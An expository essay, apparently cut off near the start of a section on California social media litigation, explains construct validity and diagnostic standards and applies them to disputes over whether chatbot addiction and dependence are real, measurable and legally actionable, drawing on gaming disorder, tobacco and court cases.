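# How disputes over whether a harm is real and measurable affect accountability for AI products

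## What construct validity means and where it matters in a claim of harm

Users of AI chatbots, their families and some public officials have accused the products of causing addiction, emotional dependence and delusions. Companies, researchers and courts disagree about whether these are real conditions in chatbot users and whether anyone can measure them. Much of the disagreement concerns construct validity, an idea from psychological testing. A construct is a property, such as addiction, that people cannot observe directly and must infer from signs. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score or label as a measure of the intended construct. Construct validity affects accountability, which here means any way of making a company answer for a harm, including liability, regulation, mandatory reporting and published testing.

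A person who says "this chatbot is addictive" makes four claims. The first is that some users have a condition that differs from liking the chatbot and using it a lot. The second is that some instrument, such as a questionnaire, an interview or a program that sorts conversations, detects that condition. The third is that the product causes it, and the fourth is that somebody, usually the company, must be held accountable for it.

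Evidence for one of these claims may offer little support for the others. A psychiatrist can accept that the condition exists but distrust every questionnaire meant to measure it. A company can concede that some heavy users are doing badly but argue that people who are already lonely seek out chatbots. A judge can believe that a harm is real but find that the law offers no remedy. The harm can also be real even if "addiction" is the wrong word for it. A student who talks to a chatbot until dawn and fails the school year has suffered functional impairment, meaning significant damage to work, study, relationships or health, whatever a clinician would call the cause.

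### How psychologists validate a measure

Construct validity was the main innovation of an American Psychological Association committee that tried, in the early 1950s, to specify what a test's developers should investigate before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by committee members Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, explained the idea. Some tests need only a criterion, an outside result that the tester cares about. For example, an employer who gives applicants a block-handling test only wants to know whether high scorers turn out to be good workers. Construct validity matters when no criterion fully defines the quality being tested, as is usually the case with anxiety, intelligence or addiction.

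Cronbach and Meehl illustrate construct validity with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the scores might instead reflect, for instance, academic ambition. In further imaginary results, X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness, .68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The high correlations fit the theory of anxiety, and the negligible ones make ambition an unlikely explanation.

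Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of expected relations a nomological network. For chatbot addiction, a network might contain the predictions that sufferers try to stop and fail, feel distress when the service goes down, and see their schoolwork or friendships deteriorate. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the study's design, and the failure alone will not show which. People also have to share the theory to agree that a test works. Cronbach and Meehl observe that if one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second person that a test works will convince the first that it is wrong. Two expert witnesses can disagree about an addiction test in the same way if one requires withdrawal symptoms and the other requires only loss of control.

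Psychologists have separate names for the kinds of evidence that go into such a judgment.

| Property | What it requires | Example from chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Consistent results across items, occasions or raters | A user who answers the same dependence questionnaire twice in a fortnight gets nearly the same score |
| Content validity | Questions that sample the whole domain | An addiction scale covers failed attempts to stop and lost sleep as well as hours of use |
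| Criterion validity | Agreement with an accepted outside standard, either now (concurrent) or later (predictive) | High scorers are the users whom a clinician, interviewing them separately, diagnoses |
| Convergent validity | Agreement between different ways of measuring the same construct | Questionnaire scores rise and fall with relatives' reports of lost control |
| Discriminant validity | Little overlap with constructs that the measure should exclude | A programmer who uses a chatbot all day at work, and is none the worse for it, scores low |

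Reliability is the easiest of these to demonstrate, and people often mistake it for validity. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske placed the two on one scale. Both are agreement between attempts to measure the same trait, with methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Answers to ten rewordings of "I love using this chatbot" would be very consistent but would not measure addiction. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high consistency among a test's items can lower its validity, unless the theory of the trait calls for it.

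A test can also fail because its scores correlate too highly with those of a test meant to measure something else. Campbell and Fiske give the George Washington Social Intelligence Test as the classic case. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary subtests correlated only .23 to .31 with one another, but each correlated .31 to .48 with the matching subtest of an ordinary test of mental alertness. These correlations did not support treating social intelligence as a separate dimension. A chatbot addiction scale could likewise end up measuring enthusiasm, loneliness or heavy but harmless use.

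Two measures can correlate partly because they share a format. In a study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with a word-association measure of courtesy. Most of what the ratings had in common came from the rating method. When survey respondents report both their dependence on a chatbot and their low mood in one sitting, part of any correlation between the two may likewise come from their style of answering.

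Researchers can sometimes put rough limits on a test's validity by squaring correlations, because the square gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a test of creativity correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the theory treats as irrelevant, and .60 with a laboratory problem that does require creativity. By Cronbach and Meehl's reckoning, at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in scores is then irrelevant and a tentative 36 per cent is relevant, so the true share that reflects creativity lies somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent. Likewise, if a scale of chatbot addiction correlated .40 with plain enthusiasm, at least 16 per cent of its reliable variation would be irrelevant to addiction. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers quantify construct validity at all, and that it remains unknown for many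 popular measures.

### Whether the attribute has to exist

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, gave the broadest account of validity in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He defined it as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. He used "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, including observation records and computerised reports, so his account would cover a company's automated count of worrying conversations as well as a questionnaire. He named two main threats to validity. A measure can be too narrow and omit part of the construct, as when a dependence scale covers hours of use but not distress. It can also be too broad and pick up something irrelevant, such as a respondent's readiness to agree with any statement.

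Messick also counted the social consequences of using a score as evidence about its validity. But he treated harm as a measurement problem only when the test measured badly, and as a problem of social policy when the test described people accurately. Critics of his view sometimes overlook this distinction.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional guidance in the United States, similarly defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores for proposed uses. Three organisations for education research, psychology and educational measurement publish it jointly (NCME, *Testing Standards*). Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, quotes the definition and adds that no definition satisfies everyone in the debate. Shepard (2016) defends the definition, arguing that interpretation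 and use form one idea because a test's designers always have some use in mind.

Denny Borsboom, a Dutch psychometrician, thinks this answers the wrong question. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. In an earlier version of the argument, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom (2003) separates validity from validation. Validation is the activity of gathering evidence, and it can be done well or badly. Validity is the property that the evidence is about, and a test has or lacks it regardless of what anyone has shown. He cannot see how someone could hold both that a test measures an attitude and that attitudes do not exist.

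*Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013) argues against Michael Kane's view that the validity of an interpretation depends on how well the evidence supports it. Its example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning bodies gave off and thought they were measuring. Kane seems to have to call the chemists' interpretation valid, even though phlogiston never existed.

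Borsboom's and Messick's accounts of validity favour different parties in a dispute over an AI product. On Borsboom's account, if a company could show that chatbot addiction does not exist, every scale for measuring it would be invalid. On Messick's account, both sides must first say what the score will be used for. Using a score to trigger a reminder to take a break needs less support than using it to justify an award of damages, and evidence for the first use does not carry over to the second.

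Borsboom seems right about the word "addiction" when an expert uses it to explain why someone could not stop, because a state that does not exist cannot explain anything. But his test is hard to meet. Researchers have to show how the attribute produces the answers, and most validation studies rely on correlations with other traits, which do not show that. A regulator deciding whether to require a warning has reason to prefer Messick's question, because the regulator can act on a score that reliably goes with lost sleep and failed courses even while psychologists disagree about what it measures.

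### How psychiatry judges a diagnosis

Diagnoses raise the same problem. Most of the diagnoses that psychiatrists use appear in two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), now in its fifth edition, and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), now in its eleventh. The ICD covers all of medicine and gives countries common codes for health statistics. Specialists convened by each body draft and revise the entries. Neither manual has an entry for addiction to chatbots. A condition can appear provisionally, as internet gaming disorder does in the DSM.

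The best-known method for testing a diagnosis comes from Eli Robins and Samuel Guze's *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970), which proposed five kinds of study: clinical description, laboratory work, exclusion of other disorders, follow-up of patients, and study of their families. Robins and Guze applied the method to schizophrenia and concluded that cases with a good prognosis were a different illness, not a mild form of the same one. For a proposed chatbot disorder, exclusion would mean checking that the patient's trouble is not simply depression, and follow-up would mean checking whether people who meet the definition this year still meet it next year.

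Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky's *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2003) points out that Robins and Guze assumed from the start that disorders are separate entities. A disorder that runs in families may be a distinct illness, or it may be the far end of a trait that varies smoothly across the population. For a diagnosis defined by its symptoms, the paper therefore asks for a "zone of rarity", a gap between the disorder and its neighbours, or between the disorder and health, into which few people fall. Most attempts to find such gaps had failed, though Kendell and Jablensky add that for most disorders nobody had done the right kind of study. Surveys of major depression also suggested there was no clear gap, since small changes in the definition produced large changes in the number of people who met it. If scores on a measure of chatbot addiction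 also fall off smoothly, any published figure for the share of users who are "addicted" could change a lot with a small change in the cut-off.

Kendell and Jablensky did not want to discard the diagnoses. They separated validity from utility, which a diagnosis has if it provides useful information about a patient's outlook and likely response to treatment. *Clinical Utility as a Criterion for Revising Psychiatric Diagnoses* calls this the only attempt at a formal definition of utility that its authors knew of. By this standard, many diagnoses of doubtful validity are invaluable. The explicit criteria in the DSM and ICD also improved reliability, because psychiatrists using them agreed with one another far more often, at least in research settings. But Kendell and Jablensky warned of reification, in which people assume that a condition is a real entity because an official manual lists it,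 and no longer question whether it is one.

This weakens the common objection that chatbot addiction has no natural boundary. Major depression doesn't have one either, and clinicians diagnose and treat it every day. Utility is harder to show for a new condition, because it takes years of follow-up to learn what happens to patients and what helps them. Borsboom's two conditions require a real attribute and a causal path from it to the score, but no gap between the sick and the well. A loss of control that varies smoothly could therefore meet his conditions and fail Kendell and Jablensky's test of validity.

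### Causation and expert evidence in court

A lawsuit adds the claim that the product caused the harm, which lawyers divide in two. General causation is whether a product can cause a kind of injury, and specific causation is whether it caused this person's injury. *Garner v. BNSF Railway*, a 2024 California appeal court decision, involved both. A son alleged that diesel exhaust at work had caused his father's non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. One of his experts estimated that exposure like the father's would produce between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, or roughly 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. The expert also gave the opinion that the exhaust was more likely than not a cause of the father's disease.

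Before a jury hears an expert on such science, a judge usually decides in an admissibility ruling whether the expert's method is sound enough. Federal courts apply the Daubert standard, named after the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The judge asks whether the expert's reasoning is reliable and fits the facts, and may consider whether the theory can be tested and has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Under the current federal rule, the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

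California's state courts follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Superior Court of California summarised the standard in *Social Media Cases* (2025), a ruling on experts in the litigation over social media. A judge should exclude an opinion that rests on material no expert could reasonably rely on, on reasons the material does not support, or on speculation. The judge may not choose between competing experts or settle a scientific controversy, so admitting an expert on addiction does not mean the judge has found that the addiction exists.

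Two California cases show how much room this leaves. In *Garner*, the trial judge had excluded the son's experts because no study linked diesel exhaust to that particular lymphoma. The appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that population studies show associations and an expert has to judge whether they are causal. It also accepted that the first victims of a new hazard should not be denied a hearing because the medical research is incomplete. The expert could reach a conclusion that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had not. That reasoning helps people who sue over new products such as chatbots.

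The 2023 *Onglyza* decision shows the limits of this latitude. An expert blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure based on a single trial, whose authors had warned that the result might be a false positive. He admitted that the result could have been due to chance. He also left out human studies that had found no link and relied on animal data he was not qualified to analyse. The appeal court upheld his exclusion. According to the Superior Court of California, the judges in both cases looked at how the expert had reasoned from incomplete evidence, and the lack of a conclusive study was not enough in itself to exclude the testimony.

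### How much proof a clinician, a regulator and a jury need

An invented example shows why one measure can serve one of these users and fail another. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users and 200 of them, or 2 per cent, are harmfully dependent on it. A questionnaire flags 90 per cent of the dependent users and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 180 dependent users and 980 others, so about 16 per cent of the people it flags are dependent.

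That is good enough for a clinician deciding whether to ask more questions. The flag has raised the chance of a problem from 2 per cent to 16, and a mistake leads only to a short conversation. Cronbach and Meehl accepted using a test this way before anyone had established its validity, as long as it only suggested possibilities for other evidence to confirm. They ruled out using such a test as the basis for a final decision.

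A regulator usually wants to know about a population. Under US consumer protection law, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Nobody has to diagnose a particular consumer. If the questionnaire's error rates are known, the regulator can also correct the count. The questionnaire flags 11.6 per cent of users. Subtracting the 10 per cent false alarm rate and dividing by 0.8, the difference between the rates at which it flags dependent and non-dependent users, gives the true figure of 2 per cent. However, a small mistake about the error rates can distort the result. If the real false alarm rate were 11 per cent and the regulator still assumed 10, the estimate would be 3.2 per cent, more than one and a half times the true figure.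 Measuring the error rates also requires an accepted way of telling who is dependent, which is missing when the construct itself is disputed.

A jury in a civil case usually has to decide whether a claim is "more likely than not" to be true. A 16 per cent chance that the plaintiff is dependent is far below that threshold, so a score from this questionnaire could not prove dependence by itself. A clinical interview and testimony from family members might be enough. Even a certain diagnosis would leave open whether the chatbot caused the condition or the plaintiff already had it, and whether the company did anything that makes it legally liable.

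The jury's standard differs from the regulator's in more than strictness. Chat logs showing that one teenager stayed up with a chatbot night after night, and school records showing what followed, may be strong evidence about that teenager, but a regulator couldn't learn from them how common such nights are.

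## How gambling and gaming became addictions in the diagnostic manuals

Gambling disorder is the established example of a behavioural addiction, an addiction to an activity rather than a substance. The American Psychiatric Association first listed it in 1980, as "pathological gambling", in the third edition of its manual (DSM-III). *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders* recounts that the association classed gambling as an impulse disorder until 2013, when it moved the condition into a DSM-5 chapter called "Substance-Related and Addictive Disorders".

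That move required a broader idea of addiction than American health officials had used a generation earlier. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Introduction, Overview, Summary, and Conclusions* (1988), which opens a Surgeon General's report on nicotine, gives three main criteria for drug dependence: compulsive use, a mood-altering effect, and behaviour that the drug reinforces. To separate dependence from other habits, researchers also had to show that a mood-altering drug entered the bloodstream, which ruled out gambling. By 2013 many researchers thought of addiction as changes in the brain's signalling systems that drugs can produce but that may also occur without a drug.

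Gambling addiction resembles drug addiction partly because of how it was defined. In *Methodological issues in behavioral addictions' research*, Loscalzo and Giannini relay the gambling researcher Alex Blaszczynski's point that Lesieur and Rosenthal modeled the diagnostic criteria they proposed for gambling in 1991 on substance addictions. A gambler who meets such criteria will have symptoms that resemble those of drug addiction, whatever the underlying causes.

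In 1995 the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg made up an "Internet Addiction Disorder" as satire, but other researchers soon studied the idea in earnest. In the same decade, the psychologist Kimberly Young produced an eight-item questionnaire. Anyone who answers yes to five or more items counts as a case. *Validation of the Social Networking Activity Intensity Scale* applies this rule to Chinese schoolchildren.

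Video games were the first online activity to reach the manuals. DSM-5 listed internet gaming disorder in 2013 as a condition that needed further research, after an international working group reviewed more than 250 articles, according to *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder*. The World Health Organization (WHO) went further and included gaming disorder as a full diagnosis in ICD-11, after a four-year consultation described in *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*. *Public health approaches and policy changes after the inclusion of gaming disorder* (Long, Bhad and colleagues, 2022) reports that WHO's member states adopted the category at the World Health Assembly in May 2019.

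### One player under two definitions

DSM-5 and ICD-11 define the problem differently. DSM-5 has nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, and a player qualifies by meeting any five within 12 months. Under ICD-11, a player must lack control over gaming, give it priority over other interests and activities, and continue despite negative consequences, normally over at least 12 months. A reviewer of *Applying Harmful Dysfunction Analysis to social media usage in adolescents* points out that the gaming must also cause marked distress or significant impairment.

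Suppose a university student plays an online strategy game for five hours most evenings for a year.

| DSM-5 criterion | Nearest part of the ICD-11 definition | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with gaming | None | Yes: he plans moves during lectures |
| Withdrawal symptoms | None | Yes: he is irritable when the server goes down |
| Tolerance, or a need for more gaming | None | Yes: two hours no longer satisfy him |
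| Failed attempts to stop or cut down | Lack of control | No: he stops for exam weeks |
| Loss of other interests | Priority over other activities | No: he still plays football |
| Excessive gaming despite negative consequences | Continuing despite negative consequences | No: nothing has gone wrong |
| Deceiving others about gaming | None | Yes: he tells his parents he plays for an hour |
| Gaming to escape a bad mood | None | Yes: he plays when he feels low |
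| Endangering or losing a relationship, job or course | Significant impairment | No: he passes everything |

The student meets five criteria, enough to meet the DSM-5 threshold, but he has none of the three features that ICD-11 requires. DSM-5 also refers to clinically significant impairment or distress, so a careful clinician might not diagnose him. A survey that only counts answers would still record him as a case.

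A player with the opposite answers can't stop, has dropped everything else, carries on regardless and fails the year. That meets the whole ICD-11 definition but only four of the DSM-5 criteria, one short of a diagnosis. Such a player would almost certainly also be preoccupied with the game, which makes five, so in practice the ICD-11 definition is the narrower one. It leaves out the five signs that an enthusiast is most likely to show.

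### The dispute over gaming disorder

In *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017), 26 researchers asked WHO to remove the proposed diagnosis of gaming disorder. Ten commentaries followed, most of them in favour of the diagnosis. Several of the original critics replied in *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* (van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues, 2018), this time asking WHO to postpone the diagnosis.

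Both sides accepted that some people's gaming is associated with serious problems. They disagreed about whether the research was good enough to justify classifying those problems as a disorder. Aarseth and colleagues considered the studies poor and the criteria too close to those for drugs and gambling. They also saw no consensus on the symptoms or how to assess them. Van Rooij and colleagues added that a formal disorder needs much stronger evidence than a research topic does, and should meet a very high standard of clinical usefulness. In *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, which had more than thirty signatories, Rumpf, Achab and colleagues replied that clinical practice and public health needed the category.

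Recent reviews support the critics' complaint about the evidence. In September 2026, *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* still found no standard definitions or screening tools. Most of the studies it covered had measured people only once, so they could not show whether gaming caused the problems. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, an August 2026 review of gaming and five other activities, reports a lack of rigorous studies that follow people over time to see whether the condition lasts and whether it impairs them. One five-year follow-up study, of the kind Robins and Guze asked for, found that excessive involvement often passed. A condition that passes can still do damage, but a clinician may reasonably treat it differently from a chronic one.

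The critics also expected many false positives, in which clinicians would diagnose and treat healthy players. Billieux, King and colleagues answered in *Functional impairment matters in the screening and diagnosis of gaming disorder* that the ICD-11 definition avoids this because it explicitly requires functional impairment. The example of the student in the table supports their argument. But the requirement only protects players if the person applying the definition checks for impairment, and most questionnaires can do little to check it. The requirement also doesn't establish what caused the impairment. A student may play all night and fail her courses because she is depressed, and she would still show impairment, heavy gaming and apparent loss of control.

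The last disagreement was about how the label would affect players without the disorder. Aarseth and colleagues predicted that it would stigmatise the millions of children who play as part of a normal life. *Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder* summarises supporters' reply that a defined disorder need not affect most players and would help clinicians build services for those in trouble. Van Rooij and colleagues granted that the label could have benefits but thought the social risks still outweighed them. Neither side had much data, since nobody can observe the effects of a diagnosis before clinicians use it.

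Researchers who agreed that behavioural addictions were being invented too readily still disagreed about gaming disorder. Two years before the open letter, Joël Billieux and Adriano Schimmenti co-wrote *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*, the best-known warning against inventing such addictions. Schimmenti then signed the letter against gaming disorder, and Billieux led a reply defending it. Someone can therefore fully accept the warning and still think that gaming disorder, with its impairment requirement, is a sound diagnosis.

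### The component model and the overpathologising argument

Many of the questionnaires that worried Billieux and Schimmenti are based on the component model of addiction, which the British psychologist Mark Griffiths set out in 2005. In this model, addiction has six components. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience) and changes their mood (mood modification). They need more of it for the same effect (tolerance) and feel bad without it (withdrawal). It causes trouble with other people or duties (conflict), and they return to it after giving it up (relapse).

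Andreassen, Torsheim and colleagues (2012), in *Development of a Facebook Addiction Scale*, wrote 18 items, three for each of six components of addiction, and kept the best item for each. The six-item test was reliable, in that its items were consistent with one another (a coefficient of .83) and scores taken three weeks apart correlated at .82. People with high scores also went to bed and got up later. Other researchers then adapted the scale by changing a word. *Development and Validation of the Social Network Addiction Scale (SNAddS-6S)*, for instance, replaces "Facebook" with "Social Networks" in the 18 original items.

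Researchers who use these scales don't agree on where addiction starts. Scores on the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, a successor to the Facebook test, run from 6 to 30. *From Emotional (Dys)Regulation to Internet Addiction* gives 24 as the best cut-off for a possible diagnosis. *Prevalence and associated factors of ADHD symptoms among higher education students*, a January 2026 study from Ethiopia, split students into high and low "addiction" at the average score of 17. A split at the average puts roughly half of any sample in the high group, even if nobody in the sample has a problem.

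Billieux, Schimmenti and their colleagues described how researchers typically come to propose a new addiction, and Loscalzo and Giannini recount the steps. Researchers start from an anecdote and assume from the outset that the behaviour is an addiction. They then base a questionnaire on the symptoms of substance addiction. Finally, they look for the risk factors associated with substance addiction and find them. Researchers have proposed addictions to tanning, tango, fortune-telling and milk tea, and more recently dependence on AI chatbots. The "ChatGPT addiction" questionnaires have drawn the same criticism.

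Anecdotes are a poor starting point because people who call themselves addicted may have another disorder, or none. Loscalzo and Giannini cite a study of players of *Star Wars* card, dice and miniatures games, and take it as a reason to distrust self-diagnosis. Some players called themselves addicted and reported functional impairment, yet scored below the test's cut-off. But the test may equally have missed people whose hobby was harming them.

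The symptoms of drug use are hard to turn into questionnaire items about behavior. Heroin users develop tolerance, needing a larger dose because the body has adapted. For internet addiction, one researcher took tolerance to mean needing more hours online and better computer equipment, and another counted the wish for new phone models as tolerance in mobile phone addiction. Gamers interviewed about playing longer said they had harder goals to reach. Withdrawal is also hard to adapt, since anyone may be irritable when an enjoyable activity stops. A relapse item for work addiction asks whether respondents have ignored people who told them to work less, so someone who has never stopped can still answer yes.

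The search for risk factors is close to circular, because a questionnaire made of addiction symptoms will tend to correlate with whatever correlates with addiction. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this looks like convergent validity, but it may come from shared wording. Tests of discriminant validity would be more informative, but their results have been poor. Loscalzo and Giannini report that salience and tolerance were only peripheral features in Fournier and colleagues' 2023 study of social media use, and that the two formed a separate factor for high engagement in a 2024 study of Instagram. These findings favour the ICD-11 definition, which does not separately require tolerance or preoccupation.

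Supporters of new diagnoses can accept most of this and still object to the conclusion. Moretta and Wegmann argue that problematic social media use can cause significant functional impairment. They propose combining the criteria for gaming disorder with signs more specific to social media, such as a preference for socialising online and fear of missing out. This partly addresses the complaint that researchers only copy drug symptoms. Others have tried to tighten the definition of behavioural addiction itself. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* sets out one version, which requires serious impairment or distress that persists. It excludes behaviour that is explained by another disorder, wilfully chosen, intense but harmless, or a way of coping.

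The exclusion of coping is the hardest to accept. Many people start drinking or gambling to cope, and psychiatrists still diagnose them. Applied strictly, this exclusion would rule out a diagnosis for a lonely person who turned to a chatbot for comfort and could not stop, one of the cases that worry people most. Excluding behaviour that another disorder explains seems more defensible, because treating that disorder may be what helps.

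As of February 2026, *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction* still listed social media use among activities researchers had proposed as potential behavioural addictions, alongside compulsive buying and excessive exercise. The absence of social media addiction from the manuals later became an argument in court.

### The offline-friend questionnaire

In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues tested the usual method on something nobody thinks is a disease. They took four published scales of Facebook or social media use, including the 2012 Facebook test, and reworded them to refer to "spending time with friends". People rated the resulting 37 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These included statements about often thinking of past times with friends, seeing friends instead of sleeping, and becoming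 irritable when unable to see them.

Satchell and colleagues recruited participants through 11 British universities and published their analysis plan beforehand. The questionnaire was completed by 807 people, of whom 640 were women, with an average age of 28. Four weeks later, 313 of them gave usable answers again. The planned single scale did not fit the data, so the researchers used three: social rumination, life disruption and affective reactions.

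The questionnaire performed well by the standards of the field. Scores taken four weeks apart correlated between .72 and .86. People who scored high on rumination and disruption were more extraverted, and higher scores on all three scales were associated with some kinds of risk-taking. Scores also rose with the hours people had spent with friends in the past week, though the correlations were modest, from .14 to .39.

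Satchell and colleagues then counted addicts by two rules adapted from the 2012 Facebook test, and the counts differed more than a hundredfold. The strict rule required a score of at least 3 on every item, and five people (0.62 per cent) qualified. The liberal rule required that score on only 19 of the 37 items, and 558 people (69 per cent) qualified. A score of 3 meant "neither agree nor disagree", so a person could be counted as an addict without agreeing with any statement.

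The 69 per cent figure is somewhat unfair to the scales that the study mocks. The 2012 rule required four items out of six, or two-thirds, whereas the study required 19 out of 37, barely half. Participants scored 3 or more on an average of 21.8 items, with a standard deviation of 7.4. If those counts followed a bell curve, a two-thirds rule would have classified a little over a third of participants as addicted. A 3 on the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale also means that a symptom happens "sometimes", which is a stronger admission than a neutral answer. But even a third would be an absurd share of people to call addicted to their friends, and it is about the same as the highest rate of social media addiction that Satchell and colleagues cite, 34 per cent.

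The scores also show that rumination contributed more than life disruption to the addiction classifications. Twenty statements belonged to the rumination scale, where the average answer was 3.34, slightly above neutral. On life disruption, which covers lost sleep and damage to work or study, the average was 2.37. A person could reach 19 items on rumination alone, with no life disruption, but an impairment requirement like the one in ICD-11 would exclude them.

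The British Psychological Society reported on the study and called a scale of friend addiction clearly absurd but the argument behind it serious. The study is strong evidence against the scoring rule and against treating a reliable scale as a valid one. It is weaker evidence about social media, because the same questionnaire item can describe a harmless habit in one setting and a harmful one in another. Satchell and colleagues conclude that researchers should establish how social media use differs from ordinary socialising before they call it a disease.

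### Tobacco as a precedent

Cigarettes show how much a definition of addiction can matter to an industry. In January 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General issued a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. One of its chapters, *Characterization of the Tobacco Habit and Beneficial Effects of Tobacco*, called smoking a "habituation" and not an addiction, using WHO's definitions of both. An addict had an overpowering need for the drug, tended to increase the dose, was generally physically dependent, and harmed both himself and society. A person with a habit had a desire for the drug but not a compulsion, little tendency to increase the dose and no physical dependence, and any harm was mainly to himself.

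The committee argued that many heavy smokers could stop abruptly without significant symptoms, that symptoms after quitting varied too much to form a characteristic withdrawal syndrome, and that nicotine's toxicity limited the dose. It also held that addiction to potent drugs arose from serious personality defects, a view few psychiatrists would now defend, and it could not believe that everyone who used tobacco, coffee or tea needed mental care. It added that calling smoking a habit did not mean it was easy to break.

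According to Mars and Ling's (2008) history of the definition, WHO had distinguished addictive from habit-forming drugs partly for drug control. Addictive drugs came under international controls, while habit-forming ones needed only national controls and warnings. On the Surgeon General's committee, the main advocate of the WHO definitions was Maurice Seevers, a pharmacologist who had been a consultant to the American Tobacco Company. He resigned the consultancy while he served but intended to resume it afterwards. One surviving member recalled that the others thought smoking was addictive but agreed with Seevers that they could not depart from WHO's classification. Yet Seevers had written in 1962 that the two terms could not be salvaged. Mars and Ling call the evidence of industry influence suggestive but not conclusive, and the American Cancer Society had nominated Seevers. The National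 Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* instead attributes the committee's classification to scientists' incomplete understanding of nicotine and their disagreement about what addiction meant.

WHO dropped the distinction later in 1964 and adopted the single term "dependence". In 1980, DSM-III listed tobacco dependence and introduced pathological gambling. According to *Politics, profit, and psychiatric diagnosis* (Hirshbein, 2014), the tobacco industry tried to challenge the tobacco diagnosis behind the scenes, while the pharmaceutical industry supported it.

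Different measures of tobacco dependence gave very different results. *Prevalence of tobacco dependence and withdrawal* reports on 1,006 middle-aged male smokers, of whom 90 per cent were dependent by the DSM-III criteria and 36 per cent by a rival set. This gap did not show that nicotine was harmless or easy to give up. In 1988 the Surgeon General's report concluded that cigarettes are addicting, that nicotine is the cause, and that the processes resemble those in heroin and cocaine addiction. Disagreement between measures of chatbot addiction would likewise not prove that there is nothing to measure. The comparison is limited, though, because researchers could give people nicotine in measured doses and trace its effects in the brain, and a game or chatbot contains no such substance to test.

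The definition of addiction mattered in court because smokers who sued over cancer had to answer the argument that they had chosen to smoke. In 1980 an employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, recorded a warning from Philip Morris's lawyers that addiction was a plaintiff's most potent weapon, because the industry could not call smoking a free choice if the smoker was addicted. In 1994 seven tobacco executives swore at a congressional hearing that nicotine was not addictive. At least one of them, James Johnston of RJ Reynolds, appealed to the older definition, saying that cigarettes did not meet it because they cause no intoxication.

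Mars and Ling read the testimony of eight expert witnesses from 1990 to 2003, four for each side. The four defence witnesses, all current or former tobacco company scientists, resisted calling tobacco addictive, and two of them explicitly used the 1964 definition. One said that people also find it hard to give up cakes and chocolate. The plaintiffs' experts, two of whom had edited the 1988 report, used that report's definition and presented it as the result of scientific progress. Eight witnesses are a small sample, and Mars and Ling chose defence experts with known ties to the industry, so the pattern may not hold for every trial.

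Mars and Ling date Philip Morris's public acceptance that smoking is addictive to October 1999. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) dates the company's admission about nicotine to 2000. Some of the industry's experts then softened their testimony. A toxicologist at RJ Reynolds who had denied in 1997 that nicotine was addictive said in 2000 that it was, by the definition in common use. Richard Carchman, a former head of research at Philip Morris, said under questioning that "nothing" had changed in the science of cigarette addiction between 1994 and 2000.

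## Social media addiction before the courts

Young users of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and their parents, have filed thousands of lawsuits in California. They allege that the platforms' design addicted minors and damaged their mental health. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Superior Court of California oversees the state cases together in Los Angeles. The plaintiffs needed experts on general causation before trial, and they put forward eleven. The companies asked Kuhl to exclude them all, but on 22 September 2025 she excluded only one.

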